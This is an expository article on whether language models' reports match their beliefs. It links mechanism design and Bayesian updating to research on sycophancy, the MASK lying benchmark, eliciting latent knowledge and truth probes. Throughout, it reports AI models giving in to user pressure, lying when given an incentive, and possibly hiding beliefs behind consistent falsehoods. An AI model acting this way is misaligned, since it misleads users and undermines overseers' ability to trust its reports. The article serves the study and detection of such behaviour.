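# Internal incentive-compatibility: when a model's reports match its beliefs

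## Beliefs, reports and incentives: the basic concepts

An AI system is internally incentive-compatible when its answers follow the evidence it receives and stay the same under influences that carry no evidence, such as insistence, flattery or a change of wording. The name comes from economics, where a mechanism such as an auction or a voting rule is incentive-compatible if no participant can do better than by reporting truthfully. The internal version applies a similar requirement to a single learned system, usually a language model.

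Suppose a user asks a language model which planet in the solar system has the shortest day, and the model correctly answers Jupiter. The user says this is wrong but gives no reason, and the model apologises and answers Saturn. Small open models often do this. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) asked three of them, each with seven to eight billion parameters, multiple-choice questions. Under insistent pressure without evidence, the models abandoned their answers 58 to 90% of the time. The leading models of 2026 are far larger, so these rates may not apply to them.

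When the model switched to Saturn, the user's insistence may have changed its belief or only its answer. Asking again in a fresh conversation will probably get Jupiter, but this only shows what the model answers when nobody is pushing, not what it believed when it answered Saturn. A better test is to stay in the same conversation and ask something that depends on the belief without raising the dispute, such as how many hours a day lasts on each planet. If the model still gives the smaller number for Jupiter, it seems to have changed only its answer. This isn't proof, because the model could have memorised the two numbers and never compared them. Researchers can also look inside the network for traces of the original answer. Yang and Yeung hold that the belief survives in such cases and can be recovered, which is why they place the failure at the stage where the model forms its report.

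### Belief, report, honesty, truth and calibration

"Belief" here means the probability, or the best guess, that a system's internal state assigns to a claim. It does not imply consciousness. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that philosophers have no agreed theory of belief and that ascribing beliefs to AI systems is controversial. They use a less demanding notion, the system's model of the world, represented as a causal diagram with probabilities attached.

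A report is what the system says about the claim: an answer, a stated confidence ("I'm 80% sure") or a caveat. The report map is the function that turns a belief, and whatever else influences the system, into a report. In the Jupiter case, it is unclear whether the user's insistence affected the belief or only the report map.

Honesty is saying what one believes, whether or not it is true. Friedl and colleagues make this exact for questions that ask for a single value. If the question is about some quantity Y, the answer y is honest when

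P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′,

where P stands for the agent's own probabilities. The answer is truthful when Y really is y, whatever the agent thinks.

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy. If the linesmen wrongly report a player offside and the referee repeats the call, his answer is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee is convinced that his linesmen have taken bribes, when in fact their reports are always correct. They report that a goal was onside, but he discounts the report and rules it offside. He is also honest and wrong, but his error comes from his mistaken belief about the linesmen. If he had allowed the goal to please the home crowd while still believing it was offside, his call would have been true but dishonest.

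This definition of honesty only requires an agent to name its best guess, so an agent that is 51% sure of an answer and one that is 99% sure of it give the same honest answer, and the difference in their confidence is lost. A stated confidence is honest only if it is the probability the agent actually holds. The term "truthful reporting" can be confusing here, because economists use it to mean reporting one's private information as it is, which is closer to honesty than to truth in the sense above.

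Calibration is a property of a whole series of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. She can easily be calibrated and still be dishonest. For example, over 200 days she might privately think rain is 90% likely on 50 days and 10% likely on the other 150. Her beliefs are calibrated if it rains on 45 of the 50 days and 15 of the 150. If she announces "30%" every morning, her public forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 60 of the 200 days, but she never reports what she believes. A developer who checks only a model's calibration could miss this dishonesty.

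Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its reports toward what the user thinks or wants to hear when the evidence doesn't justify the shift. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause in training, since all the assistants they studied had been fine-tuned with human feedback. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses in terms of 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict from those features which response a person preferred. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. A short list of readable features therefore predicts human choices about as well as a large network does, and researchers can use it to see what the feedback rewards.

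### Incentive-compatibility

Mechanism design is a branch of economics that Leonid Hurwicz founded, and one of its central problems is how to write pay scales that make people tell the truth. In 1960 he described an institution as a communication system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns them into an outcome. In 1972 he added incentive-compatibility, which originally meant that participants would not benefit from breaking the rules of the process (Ledyard, *Incentive Compatibility*, 1989). According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the theory became relevant to many applications only after this step, because many real participants are self-interested and know things that the designer does not.

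In symbols, let θ be what a participant privately knows, and let U(r, θ) be the payoff she expects from reporting r when θ is the case. The mechanism is incentive-compatible if

U(θ, θ) ≥ U(r, θ) for every possible report r.

The inequality permits ties. A lie may do as well as the truth, as long as it does no better.

Economists distinguish two main strengths of incentive-compatibility, because what a participant should expect depends on what the others do. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive-compatible if truth is best whatever the others report. The chapter *Mechanism Design* adds that truth remains optimal even for a participant who already knows the other reports. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the object is worth $100 to you and the highest rival bid is $70, you win by bidding $100, pay $70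 and gain $30. Any other bid above $70 gives the same result, and any bid below $70 loses you the object. If the highest rival bid is $120, you can win only by bidding more than that, and you would then pay $120 for something worth $100 to you. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, proves the general case by this kind of comparison. He also shows that when winners pay their own bid, an honest bidder who wins gains nothing, so everyone has a reason to bid low.

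Bayesian incentive-compatibility is weaker, requiring only that truthful reporting be best on average for a participant who does not yet know the other reports and expects them to be truthful. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) illustrates the difference with a sale. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller, and either $100 or $20 to the only potential buyer. Each trader's two possible values are equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a sale whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between them.

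This looks fair, but it can reward lying. If the seller who values the object at $0 admits it, he sells for $50 to one type of buyer and $10 to the other, an average of $30. If he claims to value it at $80, he sells only to the buyer who values it at $100, for $90. That happens half the time, so lying earns him $45 on average.

Myerson fixes this by making the lie riskier. When only one of the traders is eager to deal (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100), the sale goes through with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager trader a gain of $20. Two eager traders still deal for certain, at $50. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether honest or lying, so the seller gains nothing by lying. The drawback is that one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both traders does not happen.

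The repaired plan also depends on the traders reporting separately. Suppose the seller hears, before he answers, that the buyer has admitted to $100. He now gets $50 if he reports honestly, but claiming $80 gives him a five-in-six chance of an $80 sale, or $66.67 on average. So the plan is Bayesian incentive-compatible but not dominant-strategy incentive-compatible. A chatbot is often in a loosely similar position to this better-informed seller, since the user's opinion is already in the prompt when the model answers.

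### How far a witness should move a belief

Incentives bear on whether a report matches a belief. Whether the belief itself responds properly to evidence is a separate matter, and the usual standard for that is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

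new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio).

Under an even prior, a claim is as likely to be true as false, so its odds are 1 and its log-odds are 0. If a cue that is right 80% of the time points toward the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4. This adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-odds and raises the odds to 4 to 1, which is a belief of 0.80.

Then a witness contradicts the cue. If the witness is right 50% of the time, the testimony is a coin toss. Its likelihood ratio is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the belief stays at 0.80. If the witness is right 90% of the time, the testimony counts 9 to 1 against the claim. It takes 2.20 off the log-odds, which leaves −0.81. The odds are now 4 to 9 and the belief is 4/13, or about 0.31, so the best guess has flipped. In between there is a zone that is easy to overlook. A witness who is right 60% of the time should bring the belief down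 to about 0.73, which changes the confidence and leaves the answer alone. (All of this assumes that the cue and the witness make their mistakes independently.)

Yang and Yeung built their main test on this arithmetic. They state how reliable each witness is, so the same disagreement can count as evidence in one case and only as pressure in another. Ordinary conversation doesn't include stated reliabilities, which makes sycophancy harder to diagnose. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue in *BASIL* that a user who states a belief may be giving the model evidence, in which case some movement toward the user's view is rational. As a control, they use prompts that attribute the belief to a third party, then measure how far the model's log-odds shift when the belief is attributed to the user instead. If the model moves further for the user than for the third party, the extra movement is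 a response to who holds the belief.

In the Jupiter example, suppose the model is 98% sure of its answer, Saturn is the only alternative, and the user who objects is right about such things 90% of the time, a generous assumption. The objection lowers the odds on Jupiter from 49 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1, and the model's belief to 0.84. The model should sound less certain and still answer Jupiter. Hearing the same objection three times should add very little, since a stubborn user repeats himself whether or not he is right.

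### How the idea moved inside the model

The internal version comes partly from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a model to report what it knows about things that people cannot see for themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan of action. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe after a thief has taken it. To predict that footage, the predictor must in some sense have registered the tampering. Developers then train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is going on. The reporter might learn to translate what the predictor has worked out, or it might learn to give whatever answer a person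 watching the footage would give. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers on every training example that people label correctly.

Friedl and colleagues explain how this differs from Hurwicz's problem. Mechanism design takes what the participants want as given and arranges a particular situation so that telling the truth serves their interests. In an auction, for example, the auctioneer has to actually hand over the object. Training instead shapes what the system aims at. People then ask it questions without rewarding the answers, and its honesty has to carry over to that setting.

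Sycophancy is the everyday version of this problem, and research on it has made clear that resisting pressure is only half of the goal. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) splits sycophancy into two separate failures: giving in to assertions of authority and failing to respond to the evidence in the prompt. A model that never changes its answer avoids the first failure completely, but it also never corrects itself when the evidence shows it is wrong.

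In July 2026 Yang and Yeung combined these ideas under the name internal incentive-compatibility. A report, they wrote, should be "a function of legitimate epistemic inputs and invariant to illegitimate incentives". Their concept only partly follows the one in economics. Hurwicz defined a property of mechanisms with an inequality that compares payoffs, whereas Yang and Yeung defined a property of models that doesn't involve payoffs and can be checked by comparing a model's reports across different prompts. A model could therefore meet their criterion even if nobody had arranged for honesty to be rewarded. A developer might also reward honest answers throughout training and still end up with a model whose reports change in response to illegitimate incentives, as in the Saturn example.

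## What internal incentive-compatibility requires of the map from belief to report

Yang and Yeung's criterion is that reports should follow legitimate inputs and ignore illegitimate incentives. This combines several requirements, which are easier to separate with some notation (not theirs). Let e be the evidence in a prompt and z everything else in it, such as flattery. The evidence produces a belief b(e), and the report map turns that belief into a report R(b, z). The neutral case, in which nobody applies pressure, is z₀.

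### Invariance, responsiveness and a correct anchor

Invariance means that, on the same evidence, the report is the same whatever the incentive:

R(b(e), z) = R(b(e), z₀) for every e and every z.

Writing the belief as b(e) assumes that pressure doesn't affect it. If it does, the belief is b(e, z), and the condition has to apply to the whole chain from prompt to report. Yang and Yeung's sentence mentions only the report, so a model fails whether pressure changes its belief or only its answer. An evaluator can therefore record a failure in the Jupiter case without knowing which happened.

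Responsiveness means that evidence can change the report. At a minimum, there must be two bodies of evidence, e and e′, for which

R(b(e), z₀) ≠ R(b(e′), z₀).

A stricter version also fixes the size of the change by Bayes' rule, the standard that *BASIL* applies to the probabilities that models state.

The anchor ties each report to the right belief by requiring that R(b, z₀) = T(b), where T is a rule, chosen in advance, that gives the honest report of b. If the model is supposed to state its probability, T(b) = b.

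A model can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third. The easiest way to be invariant is to answer "50%" to everything, but a model that does this is unresponsive, and it also fails the anchor whenever it believes something other than 50%. Responsiveness is still needed as a separate condition, because a model can report its beliefs exactly even if evidence never changes them. For example, a model might be 98% sure that Jupiter has the shortest day, stay 98% sure whatever measurements it is shown, and always say "98%" regardless of pressure. This model meets the anchor and is invariant, but it is unresponsive. The fault is in b, so a condition on R alone would not detect it.

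A model that reports 1 − b gives every user the same number and responds to every piece of evidence, but always in the wrong direction. When it is 90% sure of rain, it reports 10%. An evaluator who checked only that reports stay the same under pressure and change with evidence would pass this model, because only the anchor excludes it.

A third model reports its belief when nobody has offered an opinion and otherwise agrees with whoever spoke last. It also accepts corrections from textbooks, because it treats a textbook as another speaker. Its reports are not invariant, because they can change with the opinions in the prompt while its belief stays the same.

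Real models can be closer to either of these extremes. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added suggested answers to multiple-choice questions and attributed them either to the user or to a credible source. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and the credible source's 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for Claude Opus 5. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so keeping the first answer often meant keeping an error. Opus 5 looks much better than Sonnet 5 on invariance alone, but much worse on responsiveness. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect how strongly each model held its first answer.

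### Choosing the anchor

The anchor condition leaves open what T should be. Friedl and colleagues list four ways for an uncertain agent to understand a question about some quantity: as asking whether there is a value it outright believes, how probable it finds the possible values, what value it expects on average, or what its best guess is. They choose the best guess, partly because language models mostly answer in plain assertions. They add that each of the other readings would need its own definition of honesty.

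The choice matters. Suppose an agent thinks a parcel has a 40% chance of arriving in one day, a 25% chance of arriving in two and a 35% chance of arriving in six.

| What the agent reports | Its report | What the report leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The whole distribution | 40% one day, 25% two, 35% six | Nothing |
| The most probable value | One day | How probable that value is, and all the alternatives |
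| The mean | Three days | The spread around the mean |
| Yes or no to "within two days?", with a threshold of 50% | Yes | Everything except the side of the threshold |

The mean is a delivery time that the agent considers impossible, and the answers to a question like "which planet?" have no mean. If new evidence moves the agent to a 60% chance of one day and a 40% chance of six, the most probable value is still one day, the mean is still three days, and the answer to the yes/no question is still yes. The chance of next-day delivery has gone up by half, but only the first row of the table would show the change.

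An anchor also limits how much of a model's responsiveness to testimony anyone can observe. When testimony should lower a model's confidence without changing its answer, a model that reports only its best guess gives the same report whether it weighed the testimony properly or ignored it.

A best guess can also be something the agent thinks is probably false. The agent gives next-day delivery a 40% chance, so "one day" is probably wrong by its own estimate, but it is an honest answer under Friedl and colleagues' definition. That seems fine if the listener knows she is getting a best guess, but many people would hear a confident claim. An agent that answered only when some value was more than 50% likely would have to say "I don't know" here. A caveat ("one day, but I'm far from sure") restores some of the missing information, which is a good reason to count caveats as part of the report.

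A report can differ from the model's belief and still contain everything the listener needs. Someone who knows that a model with belief b reports 1 − b can subtract the answer from 1. An overconfident model that doubles its log-odds will say 94% when it believes 80%, and halving the log-odds recovers the 80%. This works as long as different beliefs always produce different reports and the listener knows the distortion. It fails if the model says "likely" for everything between 60% and 90%. It also fails if the distortion depends on context the listener can't see. If a model reversed its probabilities only for annoyed users, "80%" could mean 80% or 20%, and a reader who saw only the answer couldn't tell which. Economists build this kind of decoding into mechanisms through the revelation principle, but people who use chatbots generally treat the number as the model's belief, so they also need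 the two to be equal.

### Payoff-optimality and causal invariance

The economists' payoff inequality and Yang and Yeung's causal condition can each hold without the other.

Suppose an object in a second-price auction is worth $100 to a bidder. She bids $100 when left alone, but $120 after the auctioneer compliments her taste. The auction is still incentive-compatible, because no bid is better for her than $100. But the compliment raised her bid even though it told her nothing about the object.

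*The Model Selection Curse* (2018) considers what incentive-compatibility means when people don't act on their incentives. Its example is a statistical procedure that chooses on a person's behalf, using a personal characteristic that she reports, though she may never think about gaming the procedure. On a purely normative interpretation, she would be well advised to misreport if the procedure is not incentive-compatible, whether or not the idea occurs to her. On a commercial interpretation, a procedure that rewards misreporting creates a market for advice on how to do it, much as search engines created a market for "search engine optimisation". Neither interpretation treats incentive-compatibility as a prediction of what she will actually report.

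The economic condition can even hold trivially, because the inequality permits ties and a flat fee for every answer therefore satisfies it. A deployed chatbot that receives nothing for any of its answers also satisfies it, since the chatbot loses nothing by being honest. This arrangement is incentive-compatible in the weak sense, but the chatbot may still agree with every user.

The reverse can also happen. The seller in Myerson's first plan earns more on average by overstating what the object is worth to him. If he tells the truth anyway, and would do so under any pricing rule, his report meets Yang and Yeung's condition even though the plan rewards lying.

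The two ideas also differ on whether a participant's reports should respond to incentives. An auction designer relies on participants who respond, because she influences their reports through payments, whereas Yang and Yeung consider a report defective if it responds to an incentive at all. Proving that a payment rule makes honesty optimal therefore doesn't show that any particular model's reports are invariant.

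### A version with a tolerance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so exact equality is too much to ask. A more practical condition allows a small difference ε:

|logit R(b, z) − logit R(b, z₀)| ≤ ε for every z on a stated list,

where logit p is the log-odds of p. If the model names an answer without giving a probability, R can be how often it names that answer over repeated runs. Log-odds are better than percentage points here because small differences matter more near certainty. Going from 50% to 55% changes the log-odds by only 0.20, whereas going from 95% to 99% changes them by 1.65.

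Responsiveness and the anchor need a separate tolerance that limits how far the neutral report can be from the right one. Without it, a model that always reports "50%" would get a perfect score.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, use the same scale to measure how far a model's expressed support for a claim follows the user's. For each claim, they fit a line to the log-odds expressed in the answers against those expressed in the prompts, then average the slopes across claims and multiply by 100. A score of 0 means that the answers don't follow the user on average. A model with a score of 20 that says 50% to a neutral user would say about 61% to a user who sounds 90% sure. In conversation, the leading models ranged from roughly 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When users assigned a task that rested on a doubtful claim, instead of asking about the claim, every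 model deferred more, and Fable 5 rose to 19, so a model that meets a tolerance in one kind of exchange may not meet it in another.

An average slope is also a weaker guarantee than the inequality above, because a model could lean toward the user on half of the claims and away on the other half, and score 0 without being invariant on any of them. The score also depends on who writes the prompts. Botas and colleagues had two models write them, and in conversation each tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's.

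The wording of the pressure makes a similar difference. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compares twelve ways of pressing a model, written by two people, with one standard script. Depending on the wording, the small model Qwen 3.5 4B gave way at rates from 22 percentage points below its rate under the standard script to 8 points above it. With only 36 questions, the figures for single wordings are rough, but the spread is large enough that a test with one script could easily mislead. The condition must hold "for every z", so it has to be tested against the worst case. An average is easier to estimate, but it can hide the one wording that works, and a user who badly wants a particular answer will keep rephrasing until he finds that wording.

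Evaluators also need to choose the neutral case carefully. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a verdict in the assistant's earlier turn and then added another user message. In the control condition, the user only remarked that he had been looking at the question again that evening. An early training checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B still abandoned the planted verdict with an average probability of 0.46, though a finished assistant may well be steadier. An evaluator who compared pressure with no second turn would blame the pressure for changes that any second message might have caused. A better measure is how much more often the model changes its answer under pressure than after a neutral remark.

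### Who decides what counts as evidence

All of this assumes that someone has already sorted the contents of a prompt into e and z, but ordinary sentences don't come sorted. "I'm an astronomer and I'm certain it's Saturn" contains a claim, a credential and a display of confidence, and each might be evidence. An astronomer is more likely than a stranger to be right about planets, although the model usually can't check that the user is one. Confidence is evidence if people who are right tend to show more of it.

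Bayes' rule can sort them. Suppose 60% of users who are right insist on their answer, and 40% of users who are wrong do. Insistence then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the user's favour, so on its own it should lower a 98% belief that the answer is Jupiter to about 97%. If users insist equally often whether they are right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and insistence belongs entirely in z. Whether an influence is evidence therefore depends on facts about the users, which can change. Once people learn that insisting works, those who are wrong will insist as often as those who are right, and insistence will stop being informative.

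Shapira and colleagues found evidence that models already treat users' claims somewhat like testimony. The more accurate a source was said to be, the more often the four leading models they tested adopted its wrong answer. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. In one condition, the researchers told the models that only a private grader would see the answer. This made little difference to how much the user's false claim swayed them. If the models had mainly been seeking the user's approval, the claim should have swayed them less. Shapira and colleagues conclude that in factual sycophancy, models give the user's assertion more weight than it deserves.

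If they are right, dividing influences into licensed and forbidden is too crude for the most common case. A user's bare assertion deserves some weight, so it isn't purely z, but a model can still go wrong by giving it too much. The list of influences also has to include how much weight each one deserves. Shapira and colleagues don't provide these weights, and say that the weight due to a user's confidence or claimed expertise depends on the system's intended role and on the stakes. A model that writes up a doctor's notes should probably accept her diagnosis, but one whose job is to catch her mistakes should accept it less readily.

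Others have tried to define where sycophancy begins. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a response sycophantic if the user gives a cue, the response shifts toward it, and the shift damages the response's "epistemic integrity", for example its factual grounding or calibration. Citing an authority, claiming expertise and pushing back all count as cues, but an appropriate update on new evidence does not count as sycophancy. This definition is sensible, but it leaves room for dispute about the last condition. Whether believing a self-described doctor damages a response depends on how strong the self-description is as evidence. Li and colleagues themselves say the boundary "must first be specified", because better detectors can't settle where it lies.

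Botas and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty through their choice of questions. They accept that a patient who believes a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic. So they use claims about the wider world, where a user is very unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks, and discard any prompt in which either of two judge models finds new evidence. This makes the measure cleaner, but it covers only that kind of question. People often ask chatbots about their own symptoms, colleagues or code, where the user knows things that the model doesn't.

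*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a test in which the same passage appears either as "a reference note" or as something the user thinks, and a good model should correct its mistakes in both cases. That standard seems right when the passage contains an argument the model can check. If the passage only asserts a fact, a reference note may deserve more weight than a stranger's opinion, and in that case a model that treated them identically would be ignoring evidence.

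Every version of the criterion must specify which influences are permitted and, for testimony, how much each should count. A model is internally incentive-compatible only relative to those choices. If a model believes a self-described astronomer, two evaluators who chose differently can agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether it passed.

### Counterfactual fairness and invariant prediction

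Researchers on algorithmic fairness met the same problem earlier, and Yang and Yeung cite their work as a forerunner. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a predictor Ŷ, a protected attribute A such as race, and a person's other observed features X. If Ŷ(a) is the prediction the person would get with attribute a, the predictor is counterfactually fair when

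P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every alternative a′. To evaluate the right-hand side, one infers the person's unobserved background factors from what is known, changes the attribute, and lets the change work through everything it affects.

Deleting the attribute is not enough to remove its effect, because other features may be correlated with it. In Kusner and colleagues' example, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than others, so they pay more even though the insurer never looks at race. Likewise, deleting "I'm a professor" from a prompt may not remove the effect of prestige if the user's vocabulary still suggests a professor.

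The definition of fairness supplies only the invariance condition. Kusner and colleagues point out that it doesn't depend on how good the predictor is, so a predictor that gives everyone the same score passes. They also take the choice of protected attributes as given. An attribute may be protected for reasons other than a lack of evidence, since it may help to predict an outcome and still be one that a decision-maker ought not to use. A developer could make a similar decision about claimed credentials. She might forbid a model to give them any weight, even if most users are truthful about their jobs, because the few who lie could do serious harm. Her model would then satisfy the invariance condition for everything on her list, but it would depart from Bayes' rule by design.

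Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is fair if it uses only factors that the protected attribute does not influence. This rule would be too strict for conversations. A user's annoyance may lead him to find a textbook passage that proves him right, and the model should still use that passage as evidence. Some variants of counterfactual fairness handle such cases by blocking the attribute's influence along some causal paths and permitting it along others.

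Choosing the alternative case also takes some judgement. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to compare and what makes one of them close to ours. Choosing a neutral reference for a pressured prompt raises the same question. An evaluator could delete the insistent message, replace it with a bland one, or keep the objection and soften its tone, and the model may answer each version differently. For text in general, *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalizes the condition using pairs of inputs that differ only through a change in z. It acknowledges that such pairs can be hard to produce, since there is no general way to automatically change, say, a document's sentiment.

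Yang and Yeung's other forerunner, *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), uses invariance to find out which variables cause an outcome. If a set of predictors consists of exactly the outcome's direct causes, the distribution of the outcome given those predictors stays the same across experimental settings, provided that nobody interferes with the outcome itself. The method therefore tests every set of predictors for this invariance, keeps the sets that pass, and looks for the variables common to all of them. Yang and Yeung instead decide beforehand what is allowed to cause a report, then require the report to be invariant to everything else.

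Peters and colleagues' method can only be as informative as the differences between the settings. If all the settings are identical, an incomplete set of causes can pass as easily as the true one. A test of a language model has the same weakness. If every user in the test is polite, a model that gives in when users insult it will pass.

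## What counts as the model's belief, and how it is read

To tell whether a report is honest, an evaluator has to compare it with a measure of the belief b that doesn't simply repeat the report. Some researchers doubt that there is anything to measure, on the grounds that a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Tracking the truth might also help a model predict text. They leave open whether any model does this, and think that attributing beliefs would be much less useful if none does.

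### Asking when nothing is at stake

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it a plain question when it has no reason to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a test of 1,500 cases. Each case concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, for example when drafting a press statement. The researchers also ask about the fact three times without that incentive, and for yes/no facts they add two questions about related details. A second language model identifies the answer given in each response, and a program compares the answers.

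The model has lied if its neutral answers agree with one another and its statement under pressure contradicts them. If the neutral answers conflict, Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief on the matter and don't count a lie. This comparison doesn't use the true answer, so a model that is consistently wrong about the poverty rate still counts as honest. The test leaves out prompts that claim there is new evidence, since a model could reasonably change its mind in response.

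In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Developers have since replaced all three models. Scale Labs keeps a leaderboard for the test that uses a private set of questions. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In a post also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers add that other versions of their honesty measure give slightly weaker correlations, and they claim only that honesty does not improve with scale.

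A reader of that post was concerned that a model can improve its honesty score by being evasive, because the score is one minus the rate of lying. No leading model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4% score must come from cases where it dodged the question or had no stable belief.

The comparison also assumes that the pressure prompt doesn't change the model's belief. If it did, even temporarily, the model's statement would contradict its neutral answer without being a lie. As a partial check, Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's pressured answers with a question, worded to take it out of its role, about whether it had just told the truth. Excluding evasive cases, its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time. This makes a change of belief a less likely explanation for most of the lies, though the check relies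 on another report from the model.

### Agreement across rewordings

A model's answer to a single neutral question might be a guess, or might depend on how the question was phrased. Evaluators usually address this by asking in several ways, including negated versions and questions whose answers follow from the claim, and accepting a belief only if the answers are consistent. Repeating the same question is a weaker check. If asked a yes/no question three times, a model that guessed at random would give the same answer every time in a quarter of cases, and a model that always guessed the same way would always pass. Indirect questions, such as how many hours a day lasts on each planet, are a stronger test because the model usually has to use the belief to answer them.

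Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often, which suggests that these models have something stable to measure. But the checks can't distinguish a belief from a lie that the model keeps consistent. A capable model could hide a belief by working out what its false claim implies and adjusting its other answers to match, and it would probably do this better than a weaker model. Checking for agreement across rewordings is therefore much more useful for ruling out beliefs that the model doesn't hold than for showing that it holds the ones it states.

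### Probes, and four standards for a belief

Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs in its activations, the numbers each layer computes when the model reads a sentence. They use a probe, a small separate model that receives some of these numbers, but not the sentence itself, and estimates whether the sentence is true, with an output such as "true" or "70% likely". Researchers train the probe on sentences they already know to be true or false, then apply it to others.

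In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy with such probes and presented them as a way to tell when a model is lying. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probes on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even when they also trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes were evidently detecting a property that accompanies truth in simple affirmative sentences. For instance, a probe that detected only whether the words in a sentence belong together would call both sentences about Paris true.

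Adding negations to the training data is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers need sentences with settled answers to train a probe, and among those sentences, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that are "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists". These properties differ from truth on the open questions where a probe would be most useful. A method by Burns and colleagues (2022) avoids truth labels and mainly requires coherence, meaning that a claim and its negation get opposite answers. Herrmann and Levinstein tested this method and found it fragile too, and they argue that too many properties other than belief are coherent in this sense.

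They conclude that an internal state should meet four standards before anyone treats it as a belief. Each is a matter of degree, and a state can do well on any one without being a belief.

| Standard | What it requires | What could pass it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | A marker for "easy to verify online" |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, and survives rewording | A marker for "most Westerners believe this" |
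| Uniformity | The same method reads it across different subjects | A marker for how often a claim appears in print |
| Use | The model draws on it, as one would on a belief, to decide what to output | In a crude test, a record of the answer it has already chosen |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though people can have false beliefs. They defend this by comparison with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter must first assume that the speaker is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, before she can discover the speaker's mistakes about less obvious ones. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring instead that the state be reasonable given the model's training data, but found this much harder to test.

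Marks and Tegmark had already found some evidence against uniformity in 2023: the direction separating a model's activations on true statements from those on false ones can differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. The case for probes as lie detectors hasn't become much stronger since. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on dishonest Claude models, and truth probes did worse than asking the model whether its own statement was true. Asking scored 0.82 on average, where the score is the chance that a method rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful statement. The best method, which put the same question to a version of the model with extra honesty training, scored 0.88.

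### Changing the activations

Probes can find information that a model contains but never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, shifted the activations from the "true" side to the "false" side, and measured the change in the probability of answering "True".

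A better test would check whether editing the model's internal state affects a task that never mentions truth. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella and a newspaper for a walk in the rain. If researchers reversed the state that supposedly represents "umbrellas help keep people dry", and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the state works as a belief. If the edit changed only the model's answer to "do umbrellas keep people dry?", the state might just be part of how the model answers that question.

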